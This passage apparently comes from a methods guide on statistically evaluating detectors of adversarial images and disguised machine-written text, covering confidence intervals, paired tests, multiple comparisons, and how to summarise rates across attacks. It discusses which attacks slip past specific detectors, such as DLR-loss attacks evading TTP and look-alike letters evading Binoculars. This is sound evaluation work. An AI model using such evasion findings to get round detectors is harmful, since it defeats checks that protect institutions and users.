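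3. Repeat both steps 1,000 times or more, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting rates as the ends of the interval.

Shill and Nandi's log-likelihood detector wrongly flagged 98% of the human documents that contained zero-width characters. They refitted the threshold in each of 1,000 bootstrap repetitions, which gave an interval from 87% to 100%. With the threshold held fixed, a Wilson interval for the same 1,440 documents would run only from about 97.7% to 99.0%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the threshold, which depends on about seven of the 720 calibration documents.

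The bootstrap can only reuse what is in the sample. If the detector caught every altered input by a wide margin, every repetition gives 100% and the interval has no width, so the rule of three is still necessary. The bootstrap also can't show how high rarer innocent documents might score, which makes it unreliable for a false-positive rate of 0.1% with only 720 calibration documents. Its intervals are also less reliable when the test draws on few sources. When Qiu redrew whole sources, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten mathematics templates. In a test of programming tasks, the intervals contained it 53% of the time with two software projects and never with one.

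## When is one detector better than another?

Two detection rates can differ because the detectors differ, because people tested them differently, or by chance. Testing both detectors in the same way removes differences in testing as an explanation. A statistical test of the gap itself then assesses whether chance could plausibly explain it.

### Making the test fair

Both detectors need the same measured FPR, the same altered inputs and the same denominator. They also need similar tuning and equally strong attacks.

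Giving two detectors the same target FPR isn't always enough to show which is better. Wan and Yang compared VoteAlign with its own support vector machine (SVM) used alone, calibrating both to a target of 0.1%. VoteAlign raised 62% fewer false alarms but missed 1.6 more attacks on average, so neither was clearly better. Wan and Yang then looked for the highest detection rate each could reach with at most 30 false alarms on the test images. Under that limit, the SVM alone did slightly better, missing 0.9 attacks on average compared with VoteAlign's 1.7. Both numbers are tiny out of 3,066 attacks, however, and only one of VoteAlign's two thresholds could be adjusted.

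If each detector's catch rate is calculated only over the inputs it caught before alteration, the two detectors will be measured on different inputs, so the tester should use one fixed list for both.

Tuning is harder to equalise. VoteAlign was trained on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images, GeoLID on 256, and most of the other detectors on none. GeoLID caught only 22% of the 40-step attacks. VoteAlign missed only about 10 of the 3,066 even when Wan and Yang cut its training set to 256 pairs, so its larger training set doesn't explain its lead over GeoLID. Detectors that never train on attacks are still at a disadvantage against this kind of attack.

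A detector's measured performance can depend as much on the software used to run an attack as on the attack itself. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises a benchmark of 102 attack implementations. The benchmark scores each implementation by how close it comes to the best result any of them achieved, across all sizes of pixel change. One well-known attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. A detector tested with the second version would look much stronger than one tested with the first.

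If the attack targets only a separate classifier, both detectors can score the same altered images. If it targets the detector itself, the altered images will differ between detectors, so the tester should start both attacks from the same original images and give each the same number of queries and restarts. Each original still yields a pair of results, one from each detector.

### Counting disagreements

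Suppose detectors A and B score the same 1,000 altered files, and A catches 970 while B catches 955. The results might break down like this:

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 945 | 25 |
| A misses | 10 | 20 |

The 965 files on which they agree don't help to decide which is better. If the detectors were equally good, each of the other 35 files would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. McNemar's test asks how often 35 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 10. With b and c for the two kinds of disagreement, the exact p-value is

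p = 2 × Σ (from k = 0 to min(b, c)) C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c)

This gives a p-value of 0.017, below the conventional limit of 0.05. But the same totals could come from 45 files that only A caught and 30 that only B caught. The p-value is then about 0.1, and the 15-file lead could easily be luck.

The exact test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its performance in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal limit of 5%, it wrongly found a difference only 2% of the time on average. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it needs fewer inputs to detect a real difference. In the two examples, the mid-p values are about 0.01 and 0.085, so the conclusions stay the same.

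Sometimes the totals are enough to show that two detectors differ. VoteAlign missed one of the 3,066 attacks, and TTP, its strongest rival, missed 136. TTP caught at most one attack that VoteAlign missed, so the p-value is tiny however the misses overlap.

### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

The Wilson interval is 95.7% to 97.9% for A and 94.0% to 96.6% for B. The intervals overlap, and they are the same whether the disagreements split 25 to 10 or 45 to 30, so they can't show whether the difference between A and B is significant.

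Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to test whether two results differ, even when the results come from separate inputs. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, gives the example of intervals from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap even though the test of the difference gives p = 0.03. Two independent errors are rarely both extreme and in opposite directions, so the standard error of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two standard errors. It is the square root of the sum of their squares.

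Sharing the inputs usually reduces it further, because both detectors tend to find the same files hard. For catches and misses, the paired standard error is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

With 25 and 10, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points. With 45 and 30, it runs from −0.2 to 3.2.

Korgialas and colleagues give a real example, although it compares two attacks on one deepfake detector instead of two detectors. The detector caught 60.4% of 713 fake images when they were altered by an older attack, ARMOR, and 55.7% when the same images were altered by ARMOR++. The Wilson intervals overlap, but 74 images evaded the detector only with ARMOR++ and 40 only with ARMOR, which gives p = 0.0019.

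In a smaller test on 200 images, they conclude that a 3.5-point difference is not significant because the intervals overlap. The same reasoning would have led them to dismiss their main result too. Their conclusion about the smaller test is still probably right. The difference is seven evasions, which would be significant only if the two attacks disagreed on nine images or fewer, and at the rate in the main test they would disagree on about 32. Checking this requires the results for each image.

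### The paired bootstrap

McNemar's test treats the inputs as independent and the thresholds as fixed. A paired bootstrap is better if the test set contains several variants of each source or the tester wants to include the uncertainty from calibration. It follows the same steps as the bootstrap for a single rate, except that both detectors use the same draws and each repetition records A's detection rate minus B's.

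Drawing separate bootstrap samples for A and B would ignore the pairing and usually make the interval too wide. The paired bootstrap also works for partial AUROC, to which McNemar's test does not apply.

### Comparing training methods

These tests compare two specific trained detectors. For a claim that one training method is better than another, the unit of analysis is the training run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language-model training, notes that 200 test questions do not provide 200 independent seeds.

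Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much different sources of randomness change a model's results. On five tasks in image recognition, language and biology, they retrained each model 200 times per source, holding the other sources fixed. Redrawing the data changed the results most. Random starting weights usually contributed less than half as much variance, although they are what most studies vary. The search for good training settings (hyperparameters) contributed about as much as the starting weights. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

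Repeating the settings search for each of 100 runs took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for a single search followed by 100 runs. The single-search method gave a much better estimate when the researchers varied all the other choices together than when they varied only the starting weights. Averaging can't remove the effect of a lucky or unlucky choice that all the runs share, so it helps to share fewer choices.

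They also simulated ways to decide whether method A beats method B. Comparing one run of each gave a winner about 10% of the time when there was no difference, and missed about 75% of the improvements worth finding. Their alternative uses the share of paired runs in which A scores higher. A is judged better if the whole confidence interval for that share lies above 50% and its upper end exceeds 75%. With 50 runs of each method, this rule reduced the two error rates to about 5% and 30%. None of the five tasks involved attacks or a low FPR, where results can vary much more from run to run.

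Few researchers can do 50 runs, and later work has looked at how much a handful can show. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, trained image and text classifiers with three seeds, with and without small changes meant to improve them. On news headlines, gains of 0.64 and 1.03 points had p-values of 0.03 and 0.003 in a t-test that ignored the pairing. A paired test that randomly flips the sign of each seed's difference gave 0.24 for both. With three seeds, this test can't give a p-value much below 0.25, even for a gain of 50 points, though Du treats the result as a useful safeguard against overclaiming. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) states the same limit for its own three-seed comparisons. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six seeds, because the smallest possible p-value with five is 0.0625, though Du expects the test to become useful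 from five.

A t-interval can exclude zero with three seeds, at the price of assuming a bell curve. For unpaired runs, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives the smallest gap that counts as significant with S runs of each method:

gap = t × s × √(2/S)

Here s is the SD over runs and t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. With an SD of 2 points, the gap must be at least 4.5 points for three runs of each detector and 1.9 points for ten. Duan and colleagues' detector had an SD of 27 points with 32 training texts. If a rival varied as much, the gap would have to be more than 60 points for three runs of each.

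Using the same seeds for two detectors reduces the variance of the measured difference between them only if their results rise and fall together, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out. The same seed doesn't give two differently built detectors comparable starting weights. Training both on the same random draw of texts is more likely to help, because an unlucky draw can make both perform worse.

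### Many detectors and many attacks

A table of eight detectors and five attacks allows 140 comparisons between pairs of detectors. If all eight were equally good, testing each comparison at a 5% error rate would still produce about seven false differences.

Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false finding. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 12 comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on, up to 0.05 for the last. The first comparison to fail and all those after it count as not significant.

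Korgialas and colleagues applied this correction when they compared ARMOR++ with twelve other attacks. Eleven p-values were below one in ten billion. The largest, 0.0019 for ARMOR, passed and would have met even the strictest limit of 0.0042. The correction covered one image collection and one detector. They ran no paired tests on the other detector or on the higher-quality images, and for those images they claim only a consistent ordering.

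The correction for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison made, including those the paper leaves out. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published ranking of nine language models on 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 possible pairs. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so couldn't use a paired test, which might have shown some of those gaps to be significant. Readers could run a paired test themselves if papers published the result for each input.

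Researchers can also divide their tests into families and correct within each, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* does with seven families of 10 to 150 tests. Smaller families mean a weaker correction, so it is best to define them before seeing the results.

### Picking the winner

Papers usually print the best result in each column in bold, often, Miller notes, without testing whether it is significantly better than the others. Suppose eight detectors all have a true detection rate of 95% and each is tested on 1,000 inputs. If their misses are unrelated, the highest of the eight scores will average about 96%. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend highlighting every method that is not significantly worse than the best.

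Choosing the best seed has the same effect. If scores vary across seeds with an SD of 2 points, the best of five seeds scores on average 2.3 points above the mean. Reporting that seed for a new detector and a single run for the older one gives the new detector an average advantage of 2.3 points, even if the two are equally good.

Tuning on the test attacks is harder to spot. A researcher who tries 20 designs and keeps the one that catches the most test attacks has made 20 comparisons, even if the paper describes only one. Nobody can correct for the extra comparisons without a record of them. The researcher should choose the design using development attacks and use the test attacks once. Wan and Yang selected their models on separate development data, but they note that earlier reports had used the same test images. What they learned from those reports could have influenced the design, although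 it is unlikely to explain the 4.4-point lead over TTP.

### How large a gap matters?

With a million shared inputs and disagreement on 3.5% of them, a gap of 0.04 percentage points would be statistically significant. Whether a gap matters in practice depends on volume. A detection rate one percentage point lower means 1,000 more missed files a month for a mail service that receives 100,000 altered files a month, but only two more missed essays a year for a university that receives 200 disguised essays a year. The comparison should also include false alarms. If the detector with the higher detection rate has an FPR 0.1 percentage points higher, and the mail service handles 10 million innocent files a month, that detector will catch the extra 1,000 altered files but raise 10,000 more false alarms.

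A gap that isn't significant doesn't show that two detectors are equal. In the 45-to-30 example, A could be as much as 3.2 points better. To claim they are equivalent, a tester has to state beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within it.

The test also has to be large enough to find the gap. Miller's sample-size formula, applied to catches and misses, is

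n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ψ − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the true gap and ψ is the share of inputs on which the detectors disagree. The two constants give an 80% chance (the test's power) of finding the gap at the 5% level. For detection rates of 96% and 95%, it gives:

| Share of inputs with disagreement | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 780 |
| 3% | 2,350 |
| 5% | 3,920 |
| 8.6% | 6,740 |

The first row applies when B misses everything that A misses, plus another 1% of the inputs. The last row applies when their misses are unrelated. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives these two limits for medical tests, which pose the same problem. A small pilot test can estimate where a pair of detectors falls between these limits. The test needs more inputs if they include several variants of each source.

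When two detectors disagree on 3.5% of 1,000 inputs, the smallest gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about 1.7 percentage points, slightly more than A's lead in the first example. Even at that power, if two laboratories test the same real difference on separate inputs, there is a 32% chance that only one of them will find it significant.

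## What does a small spread across attack types show?

If a detector has similar detection rates for many attacks, we can conclude only that it performs about equally well on those attacks, at the strengths and FPR tested. It may do worse against other attacks.

Kaul and colleagues tested their image detector on thirteen attacks. On twelve of them its TPR was between 94% and 98%, with a mean of 96.5% and an SD of 0.9 points across attacks. On the thirteenth, Gaussian blur, the TPR was 73.0 ± 10.3%, where the 10.3 apparently describes differences between reruns of that attack. The first twelve results would not have led a reader to expect this. The detector looks for a mismatch between two representations of an image. According to Kaul and colleagues, blur averages neighbouring pixels, which distorts both representations in similar ways and leaves less mismatch to find. Blur also gave the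 lowest accuracy of any attack on two other image collections.

A small spread across attack types can have several causes besides general robustness. The attacks may work in the same way, or they may all be weak. The detection rates may all be so close to 100% that they can barely differ. The detector may also be equally bad at catching every type of attack.

### Attacks that share a mechanism

Wan and Yang ran five attacks on the image classifier CLIP and measured how many successful ones each of eight detectors caught. These are the rates for four of the detectors, in per cent:

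| Detector | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 steps | APGD-CE | AutoAttack | APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 95.56 | 98.76 | 99.77 | 99.64 | 59.08 |
| CSR | 76.55 | 93.64 | 98.79 | 98.99 | 18.55 |
| Defend-CLIP | 13.80 | 10.80 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 53.91 |
| VoteAlign | 99.97 | 99.97 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.48 |

TTP pads the image and bases its score on the effect. Its first four detection rates have a mean of 98.4% and an SD of 2.0 points, which looks like consistent performance against four attacks. Including APGD-DLR lowers the mean to 90.6% and raises the SD to 17.7 points.

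The attacks differ in what they try to maximise. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the letters after its name give the loss that it increases. CE stands for cross-entropy, which PGD also uses in its standard form. DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio", a loss that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced along with APGD. With zⱼ for the classifier's raw score for class j and y for the true class, the two losses are

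CE = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

DLR = −(z_y − max zⱼ over j ≠ y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose an attacked photograph of a dog scores 10 for wolf, 9 for dog and 6 for cat. The cross-entropy is 1.33 and the DLR is 0.25. If the attack doubles all three scores, the classifier becomes more confident in the wolf label. Cross-entropy rises to 2.13, but DLR stays at 0.25. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can therefore keep increasing its loss by pushing an image deeper into the wrong class, while one that maximizes DLR gains less from doing so. TTP and CSR may depend on the traces left by this extra pushing. Defend-CLIP, which measures how CLIP's features drift as noise is added, has the opposite weakness.

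Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss because cross-entropy can make a classifier look safer than it is. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. They also blamed poor evaluations on a lack of variety in attacks, since most papers relied on PGD or weaker variants of it. They combined four different attacks into AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. For 13 of them, accuracy under attack was more than 10 percentage points lower than the original papers had reported.

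### Why AutoAttack can look like a single attack

AutoAttack includes a DLR attack, yet TTP caught 99.64% of AutoAttack's images, probably because of the order in which the attacks run. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version as running APGD-CE, then a DLR version of APGD, then a method that looks for the smallest successful change, then a random search. Each attack receives only the images on which the earlier ones failed, so the DLR attack never receives an image on which APGD-CE succeeded.

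Melis and colleagues found that AutoAttack's first stage, APGD-CE, alone accounted for roughly nine-tenths or more of its successes on three classifiers trained to resist attacks. CLIP has no such training, so APGD-CE probably fools it on nearly every image. This fits Wan and Yang's results, in which the AutoAttack rate is within one percentage point of the APGD-CE rate for all eight detectors.

AutoAttack's sequence makes sense for testing a classifier, because one successful attack shows that the classifier can be fooled on that image. But it is a poor way to find the worst case for a tampering detector, because AutoAttack keeps the first version that fools the classifier, whether or not the detector would catch it. An attacker trying to get past TTP would keep the DLR version. To measure that risk, a tester has to run every component on every image and save all the results.

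The name of a loss doesn't fully identify an attack, because attacks using the same loss can be targeted or untargeted. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, distinguish untargeted versions of APGD, which accept any wrong label, from targeted ones, which aim for a chosen wrong label and are more effective but slower. The DLR stage of AutoAttack is targeted.

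One way to see whether two attacks provide separate evidence is to compare their results across detectors. Over Wan and Yang's eight detectors, the correlation between the APGD-CE and AutoAttack rates is above 0.999, so the second column adds almost nothing to the first. Between APGD-CE and APGD-DLR it is about 0.4, although eight detectors give only a rough estimate. With A attacks and an average correlation of ρ between their results, the design effect for repeated variants of one source gives an equivalent number of unrelated attacks:

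effective number = A / (1 + (A − 1)ρ)

Five attacks with an average correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 unrelated ones.

### Weak attacks, high rates and poor detectors

Six of the eleven text alterations that Shill and Nandi took from the RAID benchmark barely change a document. They swap upper and lower case, add paragraph breaks, delete articles, change spellings between British and American, misspell words or alter numbers. Binoculars caught 74% of unaltered machine text and 67% to 72% of text altered in these six ways. Researchers who tested only these alterations could report a detection rate of 70.2 ± 2.5% and call the detector robust across six attacks. But Binoculars caught only 30% of texts in which words were replaced with synonyms and 16% of texts in which letters were replaced with look-alikes.

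Some of these alterations left many documents unchanged. About 47% of documents had no numbers the attack could change, and about 34% had no words spelled differently in British and American English. The detection rates for these attacks therefore include many unaltered documents. A tester can check for this by reporting how much each attack changes a typical input and how many inputs it leaves unchanged.

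Rates near 100% always have a small spread in percentage points, even when the number of misses varies a lot. VoteAlign's five rates have an SD of 0.2 points, yet it missed one of 3,066 images in the 40-step PGD test and 16 of about 3,060 in the APGD-DLR test. For detectors this good, the miss rates are more informative than the SD.

A detector can also be consistent because it is close to guessing. MAD, one of the older methods in Kaul and colleagues' table, learns from small sets of clean and attacked examples and is meant to adapt to new attacks. On twelve of the thirteen attacks, it caught between 50% and 58% of attacked images, with an SD of only 2.1 points, but its accuracy was between 48% and 52%. Assuming again that half the test images were clean, the TPR and accuracy imply an FPR of about 54% for all thirteen attacks. Getting nearly the same FPR each time suggests that the assumption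 is right. On those twelve attacks, then, MAD flagged about half of both the attacked and the clean images. On the remaining attack, which shifts or rotates the image, it caught 36%, so it flagged attacked images less often than clean ones.

### How much of the spread is sampling noise?

Even if a detector's true rate were the same for every attack, the measured rates would differ because each comes from a limited number of inputs. With s² for the variance of the measured rates, pₐ for the rate under attack a and nₐ for the number of inputs, an estimate of the real variance is

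real variance = s² − (1/A) × Σₐ pₐ(1 − pₐ)/nₐ

The subtracted term is the average sampling variance. For MAD's twelve similar rates, s² is 4.2 squared percentage points. If each rate comes from 1,000 images, the sampling variance is about 2.5, which is more than half of that. Subtracting it leaves about 1.8, so the real SD across these attacks is about 1.3 points instead of 2.1.

The variance of TTP's five rates, s², is 313. Assuming roughly 3,000 images per attack, the sampling variance is only about 0.2, so almost all of the spread reflects real differences between attacks.

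The correction matters most for small tests. Suppose a detector has a true rate of 95% under each of five attacks, and the tester uses 100 separate inputs for each. The measured rates will typically have an SD of about 2.2 points, even though the true rates are identical. If the formula gives a negative number, the test was too small to show any real difference between the attacks.

The formula assumes that each attack has its own inputs. But attacks usually start from the same photographs or essays, and some of these are easy or hard to detect whatever the attack. An unusually easy set raises all the rates together, which adds error to their mean but not to the differences between them, so the formula subtracts too much. A bootstrap that redraws the original photographs or essays, each with all its altered versions, gives a better estimate of the noise.

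This calculation covers only the choice of inputs. Training a detector again might make it better at one attack and worse at another, and only reruns can measure that.

### Are the attacks a random sample?

Different attacks are not repeated measurements of the same quantity, so an interval calculated from their SD may not cover the result of a new attack. For TTP's first four attacks, dividing the SD by the square root of the number of attacks gives a standard error of 1.0 and a 95% confidence interval for the mean from 95.3% to 101.6%. A range meant to contain the result of one further attack is wider, but the fifth attack gave 59.08%, well below that range's lower end of 91.4%.

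The calculation failed because it assumes that the tested attacks are a random sample of the attacks the detector will face. Researchers in other fields have made the same mistake. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes a thought experiment that the psychologist Herbert Clark used in 1973. Two researchers want to know whether people perform better on nouns or on verbs, and each tests many people on their own short list of words. One finds a significant advantage for nouns and the other for verbs. Both may be right about their own lists, but neither result supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general. Testing more people doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few words.

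Statisticians call a factor fixed when the conclusion concerns only the levels in the experiment, and random when those levels stand for a larger population. Attacks can be either, and the standard error of the mean depends on which. TTP averaged 90.6% over the five attacks. If the claim is only about these five, the standard error is 0.2 or 0.3 points, which comes from the choice of images. It rises to 17.7/√5, or 7.9 points, if the average is an estimate for a larger population of attacks, assuming the five are a random sample from it.

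The same distinction matters when comparing detectors. VoteAlign did better than TTP on all five attacks, by an average of 9.3 points. On the attack with the largest gap, it missed 16 images and TTP missed 1,251, so VoteAlign is clearly better at catching these attacks. But if we treat the five attacks as a sample of possible attacks, the 95% interval for its average lead runs from −12 to 31 points, because nearly all of the lead comes from one attack.

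We can't learn much about future attacks from either figure. Researchers tend to choose well-known attacks that have working software, and often several that are closely related. Attackers use whatever works, including unpublished methods. A security firm comes closer to random sampling if it draws altered files from its records of the past year. Its standard error then applies to next year's attacks if attackers don't change their habits.

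Mixed-effects models estimate both kinds of effect together. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) uses one to compare programs that search for relevant documents. It treats the search programs as fixed and the collections of queries as random, so its averages refer to collections in general. A similar model for detectors would be

rate = overall mean + detector + attack + (detector × attack) + noise

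The fourth term describes how much better or worse a particular detector does against a particular attack than the averages predict, as in CSR's failure on APGD-DLR. A table with one rate for each pair doesn't contain enough information to separate this term from noise. *DEPART* (2026), which compares language models across many languages and benchmarks, leaves out its most detailed interaction for this reason. A study of detectors can separate the two better by repeating the training and by reporting the number of inputs behind each rate, which lets a reader calculate the sampling noise. The random sampling of attacks is still the researcher's assumption, and fitting the model doesn't make a conveniently chosen list of attacks representative.

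### Four ways to combine the results

There are four common ways to reduce the results for several attacks to one number:

mean = (1/A) × Σₐ pₐ

weighted mean = Σₐ wₐ × pₐ, where the weights wₐ add up to 1

minimum over attacks = minₐ pₐ

share caught under every attack = (1/N) × Σᵢ minₐ c(i, a)

The last formula is the one for the worst-case rate over restarts, with attacks in place of restarts. Here c(i, a) is 1 if the detector catches input i after attack a and 0 otherwise.

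The plain mean is easy to reproduce and uses all the data, so it has little sampling noise. It is a reasonable summary when nobody knows which attacks people will use and the list has a sensible balance. However, whoever writes the list also decides how much each kind of attack counts. Binoculars' eleven rates on RAID have a mean of 62% and an SD of 20 points. The seven mildest alterations (the six above and extra spaces) average 69%, while the other four (paraphrase, synonyms, look-alike letters and zero-width characters) average 48.5%. Adding nine more edits as mild as misspelling, each with a rate of 72%, would raise the overall mean from 62% to 66% without any change to the detector.

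The average for the stronger four includes an 80% rate for zero-width characters, which is misleading because these characters also cause false alarms on most human texts. Without that rate, the average is 38%.

A mean weighted by expected use suits an operator who knows how often people use each attack. Suppose 60% of the students who disguise machine-written essays paraphrase them, 30% swap synonyms and 10% use look-alike letters. Binoculars would catch 51% of these essays (0.6 × 68% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.1 × 16%). The weights can change once students learn what works. If 50% use look-alike letters, 40% swap synonyms and 10% paraphrase, the rate drops to 27%. An operator should therefore update the weights and report them beside the result. Weights estimated from the cases a detector has caught would be too low for the attacks that evade it most often.

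The lowest detection rate across attacks suits a buyer who expects attackers to find the detector's weakest point. Adding mild edits to the test can't raise this minimum, which is 16% for Binoculars. However, it depends on which attacks the tester tried, and a study with two attacks will usually report a higher minimum than a study with twenty. Noise also biases the minimum downwards. If a detector's true rate is 95% under each of ten attacks, and each test uses 200 separate inputs, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 92.5%. A tester can avoid this bias by using half of the inputs to find the worst attack and the other half to measure the detection rate under that attack.

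The share caught under every attack is the strictest of the four, because it assumes the attacker can pick whichever version gets through. It can be much lower than the minimum when different attacks defeat the detector on different inputs. Melis and colleagues found such a gap for a classifier that hides its gradients. It withstood APGD-CE alone on 35.7% of images and the complete AutoAttack sequence on 13.5%.

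Calculating this share requires the result for each input under each attack, which papers seldom publish. The separate rates do set limits on it. It can't be higher than the lowest rate, and it is lowest if no input evades the detector under more than one attack:

1 − Σₐ (1 − pₐ) ≤ share caught under every attack ≤ minₐ pₐ

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. The table gives these limits for three detectors, assuming each detector used the same inputs throughout. Inputs and FPRs differed between detectors, so only figures within a column are comparable.

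| Summary | Binoculars, 11 attacks | TTP, 5 attacks | Kaul and colleagues' detector, 13 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62% | 90.6% | 94.7% |
| Minimum over attacks | 16% | 59.1% | 73.0% |
| Share caught under every attack | 0–16% | 53–59% | 31–73% |

The limits are narrow for TTP because one attack accounts for most of its misses. The detector in the last column has thirteen small groups of misses, and a reader can't tell from the published rates how much they overlap. An attacker with all thirteen methods could get anywhere from 27% of the images past it, if the groups overlap almost completely, to 69%, if they hardly overlap.

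### Allowing for the difficulty of an attack

Some attacks are hard for every detector, so a low rate may say more about the attack than about the detector. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, proposed a way to allow for this when comparing image classifiers. Their competitiveness ratio divides a model's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy that any model of the same kind could reach:

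competitiveness ratio = 100 × accuracy of the model / best achievable accuracy

Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy, so the benchmark estimates it by training a fairly small network specifically on each attack. The benchmark reports the average ratio over all attacks and the lowest one.

For a detector, the TPR at a fixed FPR could replace accuracy. Suppose a detector catches 60% of inputs under one attack, where a specialist detector catches 80%, and 45% under a second attack, where a specialist catches 50%. The detector reaches 75% of the specialist's rate on the first attack and 90% on the second, so it does better relative to what is possible on the second attack, even though it catches less there. This comparison helps researchers see where there is room for improvement. A buyer still needs the ordinary rates, because 55% of inputs get through under the second attack, however hard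 that attack is to detect.

Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended classifiers against nine types of attack, including pixel changes, colour shifts and small distortions of shape, each at 20 strengths. The best average ratio was 67.76, but the best worst-case ratio was only 3.30. Every classifier did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. These results show how far apart an average and a worst case can be, but they are from 2023 and concern classifiers, so they don't measure how well current detectors do.

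The two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. When Dai and colleagues trained one kind of classifier for longer, its average ratio generally rose, but its worst-case ratio fell because of elastic attacks, which stretch and bend the image. Extra training data raised the average considerably and left the worst case about the same. A team that tracked only the average would have missed that neither change improved the worst case.

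Their second measure, the stability constant, looks for sudden drops between attacks of similar difficulty. Difficulty here means the error rate of a network trained on that attack. The constant is the largest value of

|accuracy under attack 1 − accuracy under attack 2| / |difficulty of attack 1 − difficulty of attack 2|

over pairs in which the model trained on attack 1 and the two difficulties differ by at most three percentage points. A low constant means that performance changes gradually.

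A low constant can also result from poor detection or from training on few attacks. A detector that flagged half of all content, whether altered or not, would have a constant of zero. Training on more attacks can raise the constant, because each attack adds pairs in which a large drop might appear. The three classifiers with the best worst-case ratios had constants of 4,947, 5,823 and 1.75. The one with 1.75 had trained on only one of the 180 combinations of type and strength, compared with about 21 for each of the others, so its constant was the largest value over far fewer pairs. The division can also produce a huge number when two difficulties are almost equal.

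### Testing on a family left out of training

A detector may have similar rates under all the tested attacks because its developers trained it on all of them. Leave-one-family-out testing checks for this. The tester groups the attacks by mechanism, trains the detector on every group except one, and measures the TPR on the group left out. They repeat this until each family has had its turn. Here are invented results for a text detector at a fixed FPR:

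| Family | TPR with the family in training | TPR with the family left out |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 92% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 88% | 71% |
| Paraphrase | 90% | 85% |

The SD is 2 points in the middle column and 23 in the last. The detector can learn something about paraphrase from the other attack families, but most of its success on character edits depends on having character edits in its training data. The last column is therefore a better guide to how it might perform against a new kind of attack.

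Attacks have to be grouped into families by how they work. APGD-CE is technically a new attack for a detector trained on PGD, but the two follow the same loss in nearly the same way. VoteAlign, which was trained on PGD images, scored 99.48% on APGD-DLR, a more demanding test because it uses a different loss. Even so, PGD and APGD-DLR both follow the gradient of the same classifier within the same pixel limit. Dai and colleagues' framework shows such differences by listing the attacks the developer knew about separately from those in the test. Attack strength also matters, since training on changes up to one size gives only partial knowledge of a test that includes slightly larger ones.

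The left-out family must also not be used for tuning. If developers choose a threshold, a set of features or a stopping point because it works well on paraphrases, then paraphrase isn't an unseen family, even if the training data contains no paraphrases. This also applies to detectors such as Binoculars that need no training on labelled texts. The source documents in the test should be new too, or the detector may recognise the document instead of the alteration.

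Kaul and colleagues ran a test of this kind, with one split instead of a full rotation. They trained their detector on images from the fast gradient sign method and PGD, then tested it on four other attacks. It caught 100% of images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also follows gradients. It also caught 98% from Square, which searches at random, 99% from a spatial attack and 100% from one that adds a conspicuous patch. These rates are slightly higher than those in the main experiment.

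The false alarms rose too. If half the test images were clean, the reported accuracies imply FPRs of 5%, 11%, 8% and 10% for the four attacks, compared with about 1.6% in the main experiment. The test therefore doesn't show that the detector would catch as many unseen attacks at its original operating point. Feature Squeezing, which doesn't train on attacks, caught 99% of the Square images at an implied FPR of 10%, both slightly better than the detector's results. The test also left out Gaussian blur, the attack the detector had done worst on.

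Leave-one-family-out tests usually show worse performance than ordinary tests, but they can still overestimate how well a detector will catch future attacks. The developers knew of every family in the test when they designed the detector, even if they kept some out of the training data. With only three or four families, the average is also very uncertain, so it is better to report the result for each family.

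## Does the rate hold when the attacker adapts to the detector?

Most of the detection rates so far come from static attacks, which are made without regard to the detector being tested. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the alterations to evade that detector. Detection rates against adaptive attackers are often far lower, so a rate measured on static attacks is only an upper limit.

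### Why more static attacks don't close the gap

The worst-case rates in earlier sections covered only the altered versions that a tester had made. An adaptive attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε can choose from every version within that limit:

worst-case rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ min c(x′), over every x′ within ε of xᵢ

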